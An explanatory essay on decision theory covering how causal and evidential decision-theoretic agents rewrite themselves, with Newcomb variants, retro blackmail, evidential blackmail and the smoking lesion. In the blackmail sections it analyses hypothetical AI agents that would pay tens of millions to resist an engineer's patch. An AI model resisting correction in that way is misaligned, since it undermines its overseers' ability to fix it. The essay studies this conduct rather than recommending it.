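The copying does not have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that does the same as the agent 90 per cent of the time and the opposite 10 per cent of the time. If the copying process is that reliable, installing cooperation at time 1 has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and installing defection has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff as long as the two players match more than three-quarters of the time.

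It matters that the players cannot tell which of them is the original. Suppose the agent knows at time 1 that the original will be in a blue room and the copy in a red one, and cares only about what the original gets. Its best rewrite is then "defect in a blue room, cooperate in a red one", which gives the original 3 and the copy 0. If the agent instead thinks it is equally likely to wake up in either room, that policy is worth only 1.5 to it, so it installs cooperation for both players.

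### The drifting target

The agent wants the same things at time 3 as at time 1, and at both times it maximizes expected utility. But at time 3 it counts different things as effects of its choice.

A standard way to calculate effects in CDT comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts from a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent cuts the arrows leading into its own act, sets the act to each option in turn, and follows the arrows leading out. Anything it cannot reach along those arrows keeps the same probabilities whichever option it considers. Arrows lead from the rewrite at time 1 to the other player's code, but none lead there from the agent's act at time 3.

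Soares and Fallenstein use the term *optimization target* for an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen. A CDT agent's target changes over time because each new decision moves the cut to a later point in the diagram, and the agent can no longer affect anything that happened before the cut.

Drift can cost an agent money even when nobody copies it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on a wiki about mathematics and AI alignment, describes a CDT agent that expects Omega to set up Newcomb's problem. The agent first pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it takes box A as well as box B. After Omega leaves, the agent unexpectedly gets the chance to pay another $100 to send the assistant away, and it does so. If Omega foresaw this, box B is empty. The agent gets $1,000 from box A but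 has spent $200, so it would have done better never to hire the assistant.

An agent that sees the drift coming has a causal reason to stop it. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* will install a procedure that always does what would have been best by the causal counterfactual constructed at *t*. In symbols, it finds the policy π<sub>t</sub> with the highest

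E<sub>t</sub>(*u* | do(install π at *t*)),

where "do" stands for cutting the incoming arrows and setting the act by hand. After any later observation *o*, it performs π<sub>t</sub>(*o*). An unmodified CDT agent acting at a later time *s* would instead look for the act *a* with the highest

E<sub>s</sub>(*u* | do(*a* at *s*)).

The subscript on E shows that the rewritten agent ranks policies by its beliefs at *t*, as any updateless agent with that prior would. It inherits the position of the cut from the causal decision theorist it used to be. Even when it acts years later, it compares what would have followed from installing each policy at *t*.

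This procedure is son of CDT. The agent can install the general rule and, when a problem comes up, work out which policy would have been best to install at *t*. It does not have to list every problem it might meet and write down an answer to each. As Arbital points out, it needs no special clause telling it to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent therefore needs less foresight, although its beliefs at *t* must still cover the problem in some way.

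Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that any agents son of CDT builds will keep the original cutoff time. A successor with a later cutoff would treat as settled some predictions that son of CDT still considers open to influence, and would sometimes take a thousand dollars at the cost of a million. Son of CDT has no reason to build one, so the decision theory stops changing after the first rewrite.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the rewritten agent will do well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after *t*, but will still do badly in those that began before *t*. The second group can include threats that someone makes long after *t* based on the agent's original code.

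### Before and after seven o'clock

Arbital's introduction gives an example of an agent that starts out using CDT and at 7am gains the ability to rewrite itself. Later that day it will face Newcomb's problem, in which Omega makes its prediction at 9am from a scan of the agent's brain.

If Omega scans the agent at 8am, the scan will pick up whatever the agent installed at 7am. The agent therefore installs a policy of taking one box.

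If the scan took place at 6am, nothing the agent does at 7am can alter it. So the agent treats the contents of box B as fixed, just as an unmodified CDT agent does when choosing between the boxes, and installs a policy of taking both. Omega foresees this, and the agent leaves with $1,000. Omega makes its prediction two hours after the rewrite in both cases, which differ only in when the scan took place.

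The same agent would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a clone made at 8am and defect against a clone made at 6am. The older clone also gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and installs exactly the same procedure. The two still defect against each other, even though by the time they play they are as alike as any two clones could be.

Arbital compares son of CDT with *logical decision theory* (LDT), a family of theories in which an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of its decision algorithm wherever anything computes that output. An LDT agent takes one box whether Omega scanned it at 6am or at 8am. Arbital summarizes son of CDT as following LDT for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for those formed before.

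One might object that the agent has no motive to make an exception for early scans. Omega knew at 6am that the agent was going to rewrite itself at 7am. If the agent installs a policy of taking one box in every version of the problem, then Omega foresaw this and filled the box. On this view, the agent may as well install the simpler policy and collect the million.

A causal agent holds the contents of the box fixed while it compares rewrites, so it concludes that the exception earns an extra $1,000 whatever Omega has done. Agents who install the simpler policy do find the box full, but a causal agent cannot use that fact as a reason to install it. If an agent could be persuaded by "Omega foresaw what I am about to install", it would also be persuaded by "Omega foresaw which box I am about to take", and it would have taken one box without any rewrite.

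Philosophers also often judge a policy from an earlier standpoint, but they do not always require that the agent could have acted at that time. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) asks what an agent would have wanted to commit to at some point, possibly hypothetical, before it found itself in the problem. By that test, taking one box is the best policy in Newcomb's problem even when the scan is at 6am, since the agent can be judged from 5am. Son of CDT does not judge itself from 5am, because it goes back only to the first moment at which it could, and did, rewrite itself.

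### Causal reach instead of the clock

The result depends on whether the agent's choice of rewrite can causally affect the prediction. Clock times are a convenient shorthand for this, but they sometimes give the wrong answer.

Suppose a predictor is two light-hours away. At 6am a transmitter sends it the agent's code, which arrives at 8am. The predictor works out what the agent will do, and at 8:30 radios back an instruction to fill box B or leave it empty. The agent chooses at 11am. Son of CDT takes both boxes, even though the predictor learned about the agent after 7am, because nothing that happened at 7am could have reached the predictor before 9am, so the choice of rewrite had no effect on the prediction.

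The agent's rewrite may have no causal effect on a prediction even when the predictor is in the same room. Suppose Omega copies the agent's code at 6:59, before the agent rewrites itself. At noon, Omega uses the copy to calculate how the agent would have rewritten itself and what the rewritten agent will now do. A second predictor has no old copy and reads the agent's new code at noon. Both predictors end up knowing the same program, and both predict correctly. Yet Son of CDT takes two boxes from the first and gets $1,000, and takes one box from the second and gets $1,000,000, because only the second predictor's information came from the rewrite.

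Son of CDT can also take one box even when its link to Omega predates the 7am rewrite. Suppose Omega scans the agent at 6am and immediately fills or empties the box, but scans it again at 8am and corrects the contents if its prediction has changed. The rewrite determines what the second scan finds, so son of CDT takes one box.

According to Arbital's shorter article, *Son of CDT*, son of CDT acts as if it controls things that are logically correlated with its acts, but only if they are causally downstream of its creation. This causal criterion is better than clock time, but being downstream of the rewrite isn't always enough. Suppose Omega sleeps until the agent's rewrite sets off an alarm, then makes its prediction from the copy taken at 6:59. The prediction is downstream of the rewrite, which caused it to happen. But the alarm would have sounded whichever policy the agent installed, and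 Omega would have used the same old copy, so the agent has nothing to gain from installing a policy of taking one box.

The test follows from the formula for π<sub>t</sub>. Son of CDT takes account of its influence on an event *e* if

P<sub>t</sub>(*e* | do(install π at *t*))

is different for different policies π. If the probability is the same for every policy, *e* adds nothing to the comparison between them, however closely *e* matches what the agent goes on to do.

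The table applies the test to several versions of Newcomb's problem, all with a rewrite at 7am.

| Basis of the prediction | What son of CDT takes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A scan at 6am | Both boxes | The scan is already over, so no choice of rewrite can change it |
| A scan at 8am | Box B only | The scan picks up whichever policy the agent installed |
| The agent's DNA, fixed at birth | Both boxes | Rewriting a decision procedure does not alter the agent's genes |
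| A scan at 6am, corrected after another at 8am | Box B only | The later scan picks up the new policy, and Omega changes the box to match |

In the DNA case, the timing of Omega's test makes no difference, because a blood sample taken at noon would contain the same genes as one taken at birth. An LDT agent might take both boxes here too, because a gene is not a calculation of what the agent will choose and may only be correlated with the choice, like the color of the two pink calculators.

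An agent will often not know where a prediction came from. Suppose that at 7am it thinks there is a probability *r* that Omega will use an old scan and a probability 1 − *r* that it will use a new one, and that it will not be able to tell which. If Omega uses an old scan, taking one box costs $1,000. If Omega uses a new scan, taking one box gains $1,000,000 − $1,000. On balance, a policy of taking one box is better by

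(1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which is positive whenever the chance of a new scan is more than one in a thousand. Son of CDT would therefore take two boxes only if it were nearly certain that the prediction was out of its reach. With prizes closer together in size, it would take two boxes more readily.

The agent might also be able to affect a prediction based on a 6am scan. Omega could make its prediction by simulating the agent in detail, including its deliberations at 7am. An agent deliberating at 7am then couldn't be sure it was the real one. If it is the simulation, the policy it installs affects what Omega puts in the box. Let *s* be the probability it gives to being the simulation, and suppose it cares how much money the real agent gets. Installing a policy of taking one box gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, so it should install that policy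 if *s* is greater than 1/1,001.

This would lead the agent back to one-boxing by purely causal reasoning. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* examines the wider question of whether CDT can reach the best advance policy through changes in what the agent believes about its own location. The argument depends on how the predictor works. If Omega analysed the code and proved what it would do, without running anything that deliberates, the agent would have no reason to suspect that it was inside the prediction, and the entries in the table would stand.

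### Whether the agent becomes whatever its environment rewards

Someone might object that we can't conclude from any of this what a causal agent will turn into, because it will turn into whatever gets the best outcome. Arbital's introduction describes a being called Upsilon that puts a million dollars in box B only for agents that choose between "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" by taking whichever comes first in the alphabet. An agent that takes one box for any other reason finds box B empty. A CDT agent that expected to meet Upsilon would seem to have good reason to become an alphabetical agent, which is nothing like LDT.

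The objection is right about Upsilon. If Upsilon inspects agents after 7am, a CDT agent that foresees this will install the alphabetical rule for that choice. This costs it very little, because Omega pays anyone who takes one box, whatever the reason. "One-boxing" comes before "two-boxing" in the alphabet, so the agent can use the same rule with both beings and collect a million from each.

A stranger being might reward only agents that make all their choices alphabetically. That would be a much worse bargain, since such an agent would leave its umbrella at home in every downpour, "leave" coming before "take". A CDT agent would accept if the reward, multiplied by the chance of getting it, was larger than everything it expected to lose elsewhere. And it might have trouble changing its mind afterwards. Arbital notes that an agent committed to alphabetical order would approve of its own theory,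 because Alphabetical Decision Theory comes before both Causal and Logical. (It would be in more danger from a choice between "abandon this rule" and "keep this rule".)

So Arbital's summary of son of CDT holds if the problems are fair, but it is not complete for every environment, because Upsilon's problem is unfair. Some of the formal results in this field build fairness into their definitions.

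However, the objection goes too far if it means that a causal agent will become whatever kind of agent ends up richest. Suppose that at 7am the agent can rewrite itself, and it expects to spend the rest of its life meeting Omegas who scanned it at 6am. LDT agents in that position leave each meeting with a million dollars, and son of CDT leaves with a thousand. The agent still does not turn itself into an LDT agent, because it calculates that an LDT successor would leave $1,000 behind at every meeting without changing what was in the boxes.

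A causal agent adopts the procedure whose adoption it expects to *cause* the best results. The formula for π<sub>t</sub> already allows for this if the agent ranks whole procedures instead of policies. The agent cannot change earlier events by rewriting itself, in unfair problems as well as fair ones. If Upsilon had inspected the agent at 6am and never looked again, the agent would see no benefit at 7am in choosing alphabetically, and would take both boxes.

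## Retro blackmail: a threat based on the agent's original code

When the agent expected to meet Omega, treating old scans as settled only made it miss a prize. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where someone exploits the same habit to take the agent's money.

An AI agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, who is honest and can perfectly predict an agent's actions from its source code, has written a virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

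In the ordinary version of the case, the researcher reads the code the agent is running. A CDT agent pays, because once the virus is out, paying costs it $100 million and refusing costs it $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent had known that someone was about to steal its code, it would have rewritten itself to refuse. The researcher would then have read the new code and would not have released the virus.

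*Retro blackmail* changes the order of events. The researcher first obtains the agent's original source code, the agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself, and the researcher then decides whether to release the virus. Both know this. The researcher therefore has to work out from the original code how the agent will rewrite itself, if at all, and whether the resulting agent will pay.

The obvious fix is a patch that makes the agent refuse. If the original code will lead the agent to install the patch, the researcher can deduce this and will not release the virus. A CDT agent still won't install the patch.

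### Why the causal agent declines the patch

The researcher reconstructs the agent from the stolen code and makes a decision based on what this *copy* does. Nothing the agent does now causally affects the copy, so the agent assigns a fixed probability *q* to the copy declining the patch. It then compares its possible losses.

| | Copy installs the patch | Copy declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | $0 | $150 million |
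| Agent declines the patch | $0 | $100 million |

If the copy installs the patch, the researcher expects a refusal and doesn't release the virus, so the agent's own choice makes no difference. If the copy declines, the researcher releases the virus, and the agent would rather be able to pay. In millions of dollars, the expected loss is 150*q* with the patch and 100*q* without it, so installing the patch increases the expected loss by 50*q*.

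The agent also knows that the copy runs the same code. Once it concludes that it will decline the patch, it can infer that the copy will decline too, which raises *q* towards 1 and makes the patch look even worse. If a CDT agent were certain that the copy would install the patch, it would be indifferent, since both its expected losses would be zero, but with any doubt it would prefer to decline.

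If the agent is certain that the copy will stay unpatched, it should be willing to pay any amount under $50 million to stay unpatched itself. Soares and Fallenstein put the figure at $49 million. An agent that paid this and then paid the researcher would have lost $149 million altogether.

So a CDT agent would resist some repairs as well as fail to make them. Anyone would consider some of this resistance sensible. Suppose an engineer installs the patch after the theft, and nobody could have foreseen this from the original code. The researcher predicts payment and releases the virus, but the patched agent refuses to pay and loses $150 million. The patch protects the agent only if the researcher can foresee it, which is possible when the agent's own code leads it to install the patch.

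An agent that treats the copy's choice as its own reasons that the two will reach the same answer, because they have the same code and face the same question. It therefore ignores the cells of the table in which they differ. It loses nothing if both install the patch and $100 million if both decline, so it installs the patch. The researcher deduces this from the original code and does not release the virus.

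### Variations on the case

If the researcher can inspect the agent's current code, the CDT agent's answer changes, because installing the patch causes the researcher to predict a refusal, which saves the agent $100 million.

Installing the patch before the theft helps the agent only if it changes the code that the researcher gets. If the thief will take whatever code the agent is running, the agent installs the patch and is safe. If the thief will take an archived copy of the original, the agent declines the patch, even though the theft is still in the future, because rewriting itself does not alter the archive. It would, however, pay to have the archive destroyed, because the researcher would then have nothing to predict from.

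The agent may not know which code the researcher will read. Let *r* be the probability that it is the current code, and suppose the agent is sure that the copy would decline the patch. The patch saves $100 million if the researcher reads the current code and costs $50 million otherwise, so the agent installs it if

100*r* > 50(1 − *r*),

which means that *r* must be more than one third. In Newcomb's problem, a chance of just over one in a thousand that Omega would use a new scan was enough. The threshold is higher here because the sums at stake are closer together. If the agent were only half sure that the copy would decline, the patch would cost it an expected $25 million when the researcher used the old code, and *r* would only have to exceed one fifth.

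If the researcher runs the copy in full detail, the agent may suspect that it is the copy, just as it might if Omega simulated its deliberations. The patch saves the real agent $100 million if the agent installing it is the copy, and costs at most $50 million if not, so it is worth installing whenever the chance of being the copy is more than one in three.

People seldom face anything like retro blackmail. A footnote in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that almost nobody has had their earlier self predicted in enough detail for it to matter. This is compatible with the claim in Soares's essay *newcomblike problems are the norm* that people constantly act on guesses about what others will do. In one of its examples, a job candidate knows that planning to be timid in the interview will make them look shy when they walk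 in, and so lose them a $100,000 job. The candidate can fix this by resolving to be bold, because the interviewer sees them as they are that day, whereas a program's original code can stay unchanged in an archive for years.

### Whether the agent could reason its way out

The opening post of the forum thread *Why isn't the following decision theory optimal?* proposes that an agent do whatever a CDT agent would wish it had precommitted to doing, a rule that seems to handle every kind of blackmail. The first version asked the agent to imagine it had known in advance that it would end up in its present situation. A reader pointed out that this agent would pay, since an agent certain to face the threat is better off committing to pay. The poster then changed the rule so that the earlier agent had only considered the situation possible. In that case, committing to refuse makes the threat less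 likely, so the rule recommends refusing.

The poster thought that an agent with this rule would handle retro blackmail correctly even if it had started out using CDT and the researcher held its original code. Someone who co-wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* replied that a CDT agent would not commit itself to refusing, even if it had the chance before the theft. The poster accepted that a pure CDT agent might never adopt the rule, but suggested that people, who are not pure CDT agents, could adopt it and benefit.

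The rule makes the agent refuse to pay, but refusing is profitable only if the researcher expects it. If a CDT agent came to follow the rule through an accident that nobody could predict from its original code, the researcher would release the virus and the agent would lose $150 million. To prevent the threat, the original code must itself lead the agent to adopt the rule, but a CDT agent's reasoning leads it to reject the rule.

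The imagined commitment would also have to predate the original code, because only then could it have shaped both the agent and the copy. The paper's author agreed that backdating works when two programs share a source in this way. It does not work for two AIs that alien species build independently, too far apart to have influenced each other, even if their decision algorithms happen to give matching answers. However early one AI imagines making its commitment, that commitment would have no effect on the other.

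### Whether declining is a mistake

A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still deny that the agent has made a mistake. On this view, the researcher already has the code and nothing the agent does can change the prediction, so the agent does the best it can with what remains. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends paying an ordinary blackmailer for the same reason. In his example, paying $1 once would save you from ruin, you will never face such a situation again, and the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. A refuser might argue that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this irrelevant because the threat has already arrived and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

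Critics reply that agents who reason otherwise do not receive the threat. One reader of Schwarz's essay argues that a refuser can never face the threat and be ruined if the blackmailer is infallible, and that this happens only rarely if the blackmailer makes mistakes. In retro blackmail, suppose the researcher wrongly predicts each kind of agent with probability *e*, and releases the virus whenever the agent is predicted to pay. An agent whose code leads it to refuse then has an expected loss of 150*e*, and one whose code leads it to pay has an expected loss of 100(1 − *e*). Refusers do better as long as the researcher is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

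Schwarz agrees that purely selfish agents who refuse to pay often do better on average. But he doesn't think this is the right test, and would rather compare how agents do across many decision problems, however they came to face them. The CDT agent does better by that test, since it loses $100 million while a refuser would lose $150 million. He admits that he cannot prove his test is better.

Average wealth is a weak argument for a decision theory. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that for almost any two theories, each does better on average in some cases. A refuser's advantage also depends on whether blackmailers can recognize a refuser. A comment on *Blackmail, continued* gives the example of ten updateless agents among a thousand CDT agents. With the sums from retro blackmail, a blackmailer who could not tell them apart would expect to make about $97.5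 million from each threat, and would threaten everyone. In retro blackmail, the researcher has the agent's code and so can recognize a refuser.

Whichever test is right, designers cannot leave this problem to the agent. Suppose a designer follows CDT and wants exactly what the agent will want. Before the original code exists, the designer's choice of code will affect what the researcher later reads, so the designer would pay up to $100 million to make the agent refuse. Once the researcher has the code, the agent would pay almost $50 million to stay as it is. A causal theorist can say that both are right, since they can affect different things. But even by purely causal standards, a designer who relied on the agent to protect itself later would be making an expensive mistake.

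Schwarz suggests making a CDT agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about. A vengeful CDT agent would rather suffer than give in. In retro blackmail, its dislike of giving in would have to outweigh a loss of $50 million and be part of its original code. An agent without this dislike would not add it after the theft, because by its current values the change could only turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million.

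A self-modifying agent removes only the weaknesses it can recognize using its starting theory. A CDT agent recognizes its weakness to ordinary blackmail because it can see that a rewrite would cause the researcher to leave it alone. In retro blackmail, it sees no such benefit. dxu, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, concludes that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself, and blames the prior it starts with. But no value of *q* makes the patch look profitable, so the agent would need a different way of working out what depends on its choice, not just different beliefs about what the copy will do.

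Soares and Fallenstein consider an updateless variant of CDT, which chooses whole policies instead of single acts. It refuses to pay the ordinary blackmailer but still pays the retro blackmailer, because its choice of policy, like its choice of act, has no causal effect on the stolen code.

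## What an evidential decision theorist rewrites itself into

In retro blackmail, an EDT agent that doesn't yet know whether the virus is out would install the patch that a CDT agent declines. Installing the patch is evidence that the copy installs it too and that the researcher doesn't release the virus, whereas declining is evidence that the researcher releases it.

If the agent learns that the virus is out before it can rewrite itself, adopting the patch is no longer evidence that the researcher held the virus back. The agent would rather be able to pay, so it too declines the patch. Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable under self-modification in much the same way as CDT, and for similar reasons. But a CDT agent treats a prediction as settled once the agent can no longer affect it, while an EDT agent does so only after learning what the prediction was.

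### A boundary set by knowledge

Son of EDT follows the policy π<sub>t</sub> with the highest

E<sub>t</sub>(*u* | install π at *t*),

and after any later observation *o* it performs π<sub>t</sub>(*o*). The formula for son of CDT had a "do" in it, which is missing here because an EDT agent cuts no arrows. It asks what it would expect if it learned that it was about to install π. An event *e* matters to the comparison if

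P<sub>t</sub>(*e* | install π at *t*)

is different for different policies, whether or not installing them has any effect on *e*. A prediction made yesterday can pass this test. It fails if the agent already knows what the prediction was, because conditioning on further news cannot move a probability of 0 or 1.

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent has nothing to gain from a rewrite. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a contract that costs the agent $300,000 and fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the prediction has not yet been made, but an EDT agent never signs, because it would take one box anyway.

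Knowledge comes in degrees, so the boundary is not sharp. Suppose that before the rewrite, a guard who has looked into the opaque box, box B, tells the agent that the box is full, and that the guard is wrong once in a thousand times. If the predictor is 99 per cent reliable, the agent's probability that box B is full is about 0.91 if it takes both boxes and almost 1 if it takes only box B. That difference is worth about $90,000, far more than the extra $1,000 from taking both, so the agent still takes only box B. It would take both only if the guard were wrong less than about once in 99,000 times.

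An EDT agent also needs some doubt about what it will do, since it cannot condition on an act to which it assigns probability zero. A little doubt may not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that is choosing between $1 and $100 and is almost certain it will take the $1. It thinks it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had struck it, in which case it would need a $1,000 check-up. It therefore expects a net loss of $900 if it takes the $100, so it takes the $1. An agent convinced that only a malfunction could make it edit its own code might leave the code alone for the same reason.

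### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Transparent boxes show most clearly how much depends on when the agent learns something. The predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose she scans the agent and sets out the boxes at 6am, the agent can rewrite itself at 7am, and it first looks at the boxes at 8am. With a 99 per cent reliable predictor, the agent at 7am compares these policies:

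- take only box B if it is full, and both boxes if B is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- take both boxes whatever it sees: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The agent therefore installs the policy of taking only box B when it is full. Taking only box B even when it is empty would be worth $10 less, because the predictor occasionally makes a mistake. The predictor foresaw this policy at 6am, so at 8am the agent usually sees a million dollars in box B and takes only that box.

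If the agent instead looks in box B at 6:30, half an hour before it can rewrite itself, it usually finds it empty, because the predictor foresaw that an EDT agent that had already looked would install a policy of taking both boxes. If the predictor made a mistake and box B is full, the agent still installs that policy at 7am, since taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only box B yields $1,000,000.

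An EDT agent that cannot rewrite itself may pay to stay ignorant. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a game in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. The agent expects that it would take both boxes if it knew the contents, and that the predictor has allowed for this, so it pays. With a 99 per cent reliable predictor, it would pay up to $979,000. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the agent would rather commit to taking one box whatever it learned, but their game doesn't allow this. An agent that could rewrite itself could make that commitment. If it gained this ability at 7am, it would pay a great deal to avoid looking in the box at 6:30, but would not mind looking at 8am.

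### Evidential Blackmail

In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent loses a prize if it learns the contents of the box before choosing. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, it hands over money.

An AI agent has invested in a company and hears rumours about its chief executive. It thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and can predict perfectly from the agent's code whether it would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message in just two situations: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

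Once the message has arrived, an EDT agent expects to lose $100 million if it pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and $150 million if it refuses, because refusing is evidence that there is one. It therefore pays, although the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal.

Before any message, the same agent can work out from these figures what each policy would cost, in millions of dollars.

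| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Message comes, loses 100 | No message, loses 150 | 99.6 + 0.6 = 100.2 |
| Refuse if asked | No message, loses 0 | Message comes, loses 150 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |

The scandal costs the agent $0.6 million in expectation whether its policy is to pay or to refuse. A policy of paying adds $99.6 million to the expected cost, so an EDT agent that can rewrite itself before hearing from the researcher will rewrite itself to refuse. It would do so even if the researcher had already made the prediction and decided whether to write, as long as the agent did not know the outcome.

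Once it learns that a message has come, it wants the opposite. If an engineer then offered to make it refuse, it would pay any amount under $50 million to prevent the change, since refusing would be evidence of a $150 million loss. A CDT agent needs no rewrite in this case. It favors refusing both before and after the message arrives because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the same story about a house that may have termites, and use it against the *tickle defence* of EDT. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent that notices its own inclinations already has the evidence its act would provide, so it learns nothing more about a gene or a lesion by acting. But even an EDT agent with perfect knowledge of itself pays here, because the message ties its choice to the scandal.

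Isaacs and Levinstein describe a related case without a predictor. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. A light then flashes in each of two rounds. If the coin landed tails, the light is red nine times in ten, and if it landed heads, the light is green nine times in ten. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too, and then he forgets the round. He is sure that he will always choose the same way. An EDT agent in his place pays on seeing red, because if it is the kind of agent that pays, the light may be red only because it paid in the earlier round, which makes red weaker evidence of tails. Before any light has flashed, however, the chance of torture is one half under either policy, and paying only costs money. An EDT agent that could rewrite itself at that point would make itself refuse to pay.

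### Sequential policy EDT

Son of EDT resembles a theory that Everitt, Leike and Hutter call *sequential policy EDT*. An agent following it treats its whole future policy, not just its next act, as evidence about what it will observe next. But they also require the policy to be time consistent, meaning that after every possible history it must prescribe the act that looks best at that point.

This requirement makes sequential policy EDT and son of EDT behave differently in a version of Newcomb's problem, considered by Everitt and colleagues, where the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Sequential policy EDT cannot prescribe "look, then take only the opaque box", because taking both boxes would seem better once the agent had looked. An agent following it therefore avoids looking. A son of EDT agent can look and still take one box, since it no longer chooses by what seems best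 after looking.

Treating a whole policy as evidence can also mislead an agent. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. An agent using sequential policy EDT reflects at the outset that it would not pet the kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that treats only its next act as evidence goes to the doctor, because it does not yet count how it would treat the kitten as evidence of its health. Son of EDT could make the same mistake as the first agent, since it too treats its policy as evidence of its health.

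Son of EDT still has some attractions as a design. It makes its commitments using everything it has learned so far, including any mathematics, so it does not depend on the beliefs of a less informed earlier self. It also does well in the Newcomb-like problems it anticipated, which is arguably all we can reasonably ask. People who try to work out what kind of agent would be best do something similar, since they use what they already know to choose a policy for something else to follow.

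The main objection is that son of EDT is hard to describe. EDT does not *tile*, meaning that an EDT agent can have a motive to remove EDT from its later selves. Such an agent might make a series of increasingly strange changes and end up with a policy that nobody understands. It could avoid this series by installing a complete policy that also covers later rewrites, but that policy could still be incomprehensible. An agent that rewrote itself as soon as it existed would also have to choose its commitments knowing almost nothing.

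### A correlation that an early rewrite does not remove

In Evidential Blackmail, paying is correlated with the absence of a scandal only once the message has arrived, so an agent that rewrites itself earlier escapes the problem. A misleading correlation that existed from the start would be a more serious problem for EDT. The smoking case, in which smoking is harmless but a gene or lesion causes both smoking and cancer, is a flawed example of this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be evidence of anything. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses causal diagrams to reach a similar conclusion: the lesion can affect who smokes only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT.

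*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses whether the lesion might instead work by influencing which decision theory people use. An EDT agent would then have to treat any rewrite of its decision theory as evidence about whether it has the lesion. The objection is that a realistic lesion would also encourage smoking among people who have never heard that smoking is evidence of it, and for whom EDT and CDT recommend the same choice.

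Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* repairs the case by making agents ignorant of their own values. Half the robots are smoke-lovers, for whom smoking is worth 10, and for the other half it is worth −1. Being destroyed is worth −100 to both kinds. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not. Each robot uses its utility function to calculate what to do, but the part of it that holds beliefs has no access to that function, and the robot cannot observe its own calculations, so it can learn which kind it is only from its actions.

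A smoke-lover that follows CDT smokes, because smoking adds 10 and has no effect on the hunter. One that follows EDT smokes only if doing so raises its probability of being a smoke-lover by at most 0.1, since a larger rise would reduce its expected utility by more than 10. Demski has the robots occasionally act at random so that they have something to condition on. A commenter worked out that in the resulting equilibrium, with equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the others, who smoke only at random. If the random rate is one in a thousand, 99.85 per cent of smoke-lovers abstain, but the hunter still destroys them.

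Demski then considers *updateless EDT*, which follows the policy an EDT agent would choose as soon as it came into existence. It does no better, because a smoke-lover's utility function already shapes that choice. Installing the policy "smoke" is therefore as much evidence of being a smoke-lover as smoking is, and the agent has no earlier state of ignorance in which choosing the policy would not be such evidence.

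One commenter replied that the same kind of ignorance can also lead CDT to the worse choice. Suppose the robots do not mind destruction, and smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 if the hunter destroys it afterwards but −90 if it survives and becomes ill. Other robots get −100 from smoking, and abstaining is worth 0 to everyone. Since the hunter destroys all smoke-lovers, they would do best to smoke. A smoke-lover following CDT thinks it has an even chance of being either kind, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. A smoke-lover following EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, values smoking at 10, and smokes.

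Another commenter defended CDT's answer by comparing smoking to picking up a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. If you cannot tell which you are, and most people are evil, leaving the sword alone seems sensible. You might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and conclude that you are good, but the robots have no such feelings.

The commenter who proposed the counterexample blamed the way the robots calculate. A smoke-lover considers that it might be the other kind of robot, but still uses a smoke-lover's utilities for that case. If it used each kind's own utilities for the corresponding case, it would learn nothing about its values from its act, and the problem would disappear.

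A commenter tried to rescue updateless EDT by letting a robot install a program that can consult its true utility function. Robots that like smoking and robots that don't might then both turn themselves into CDT agents. Demski answered that a robot that doesn't like smoking would be afraid to do this, because it doesn't know its own tastes and the new program might smoke. It would rather write a dislike of smoking directly into the program, but that choice would be evidence about which kind of robot it was. The commenter agreed.

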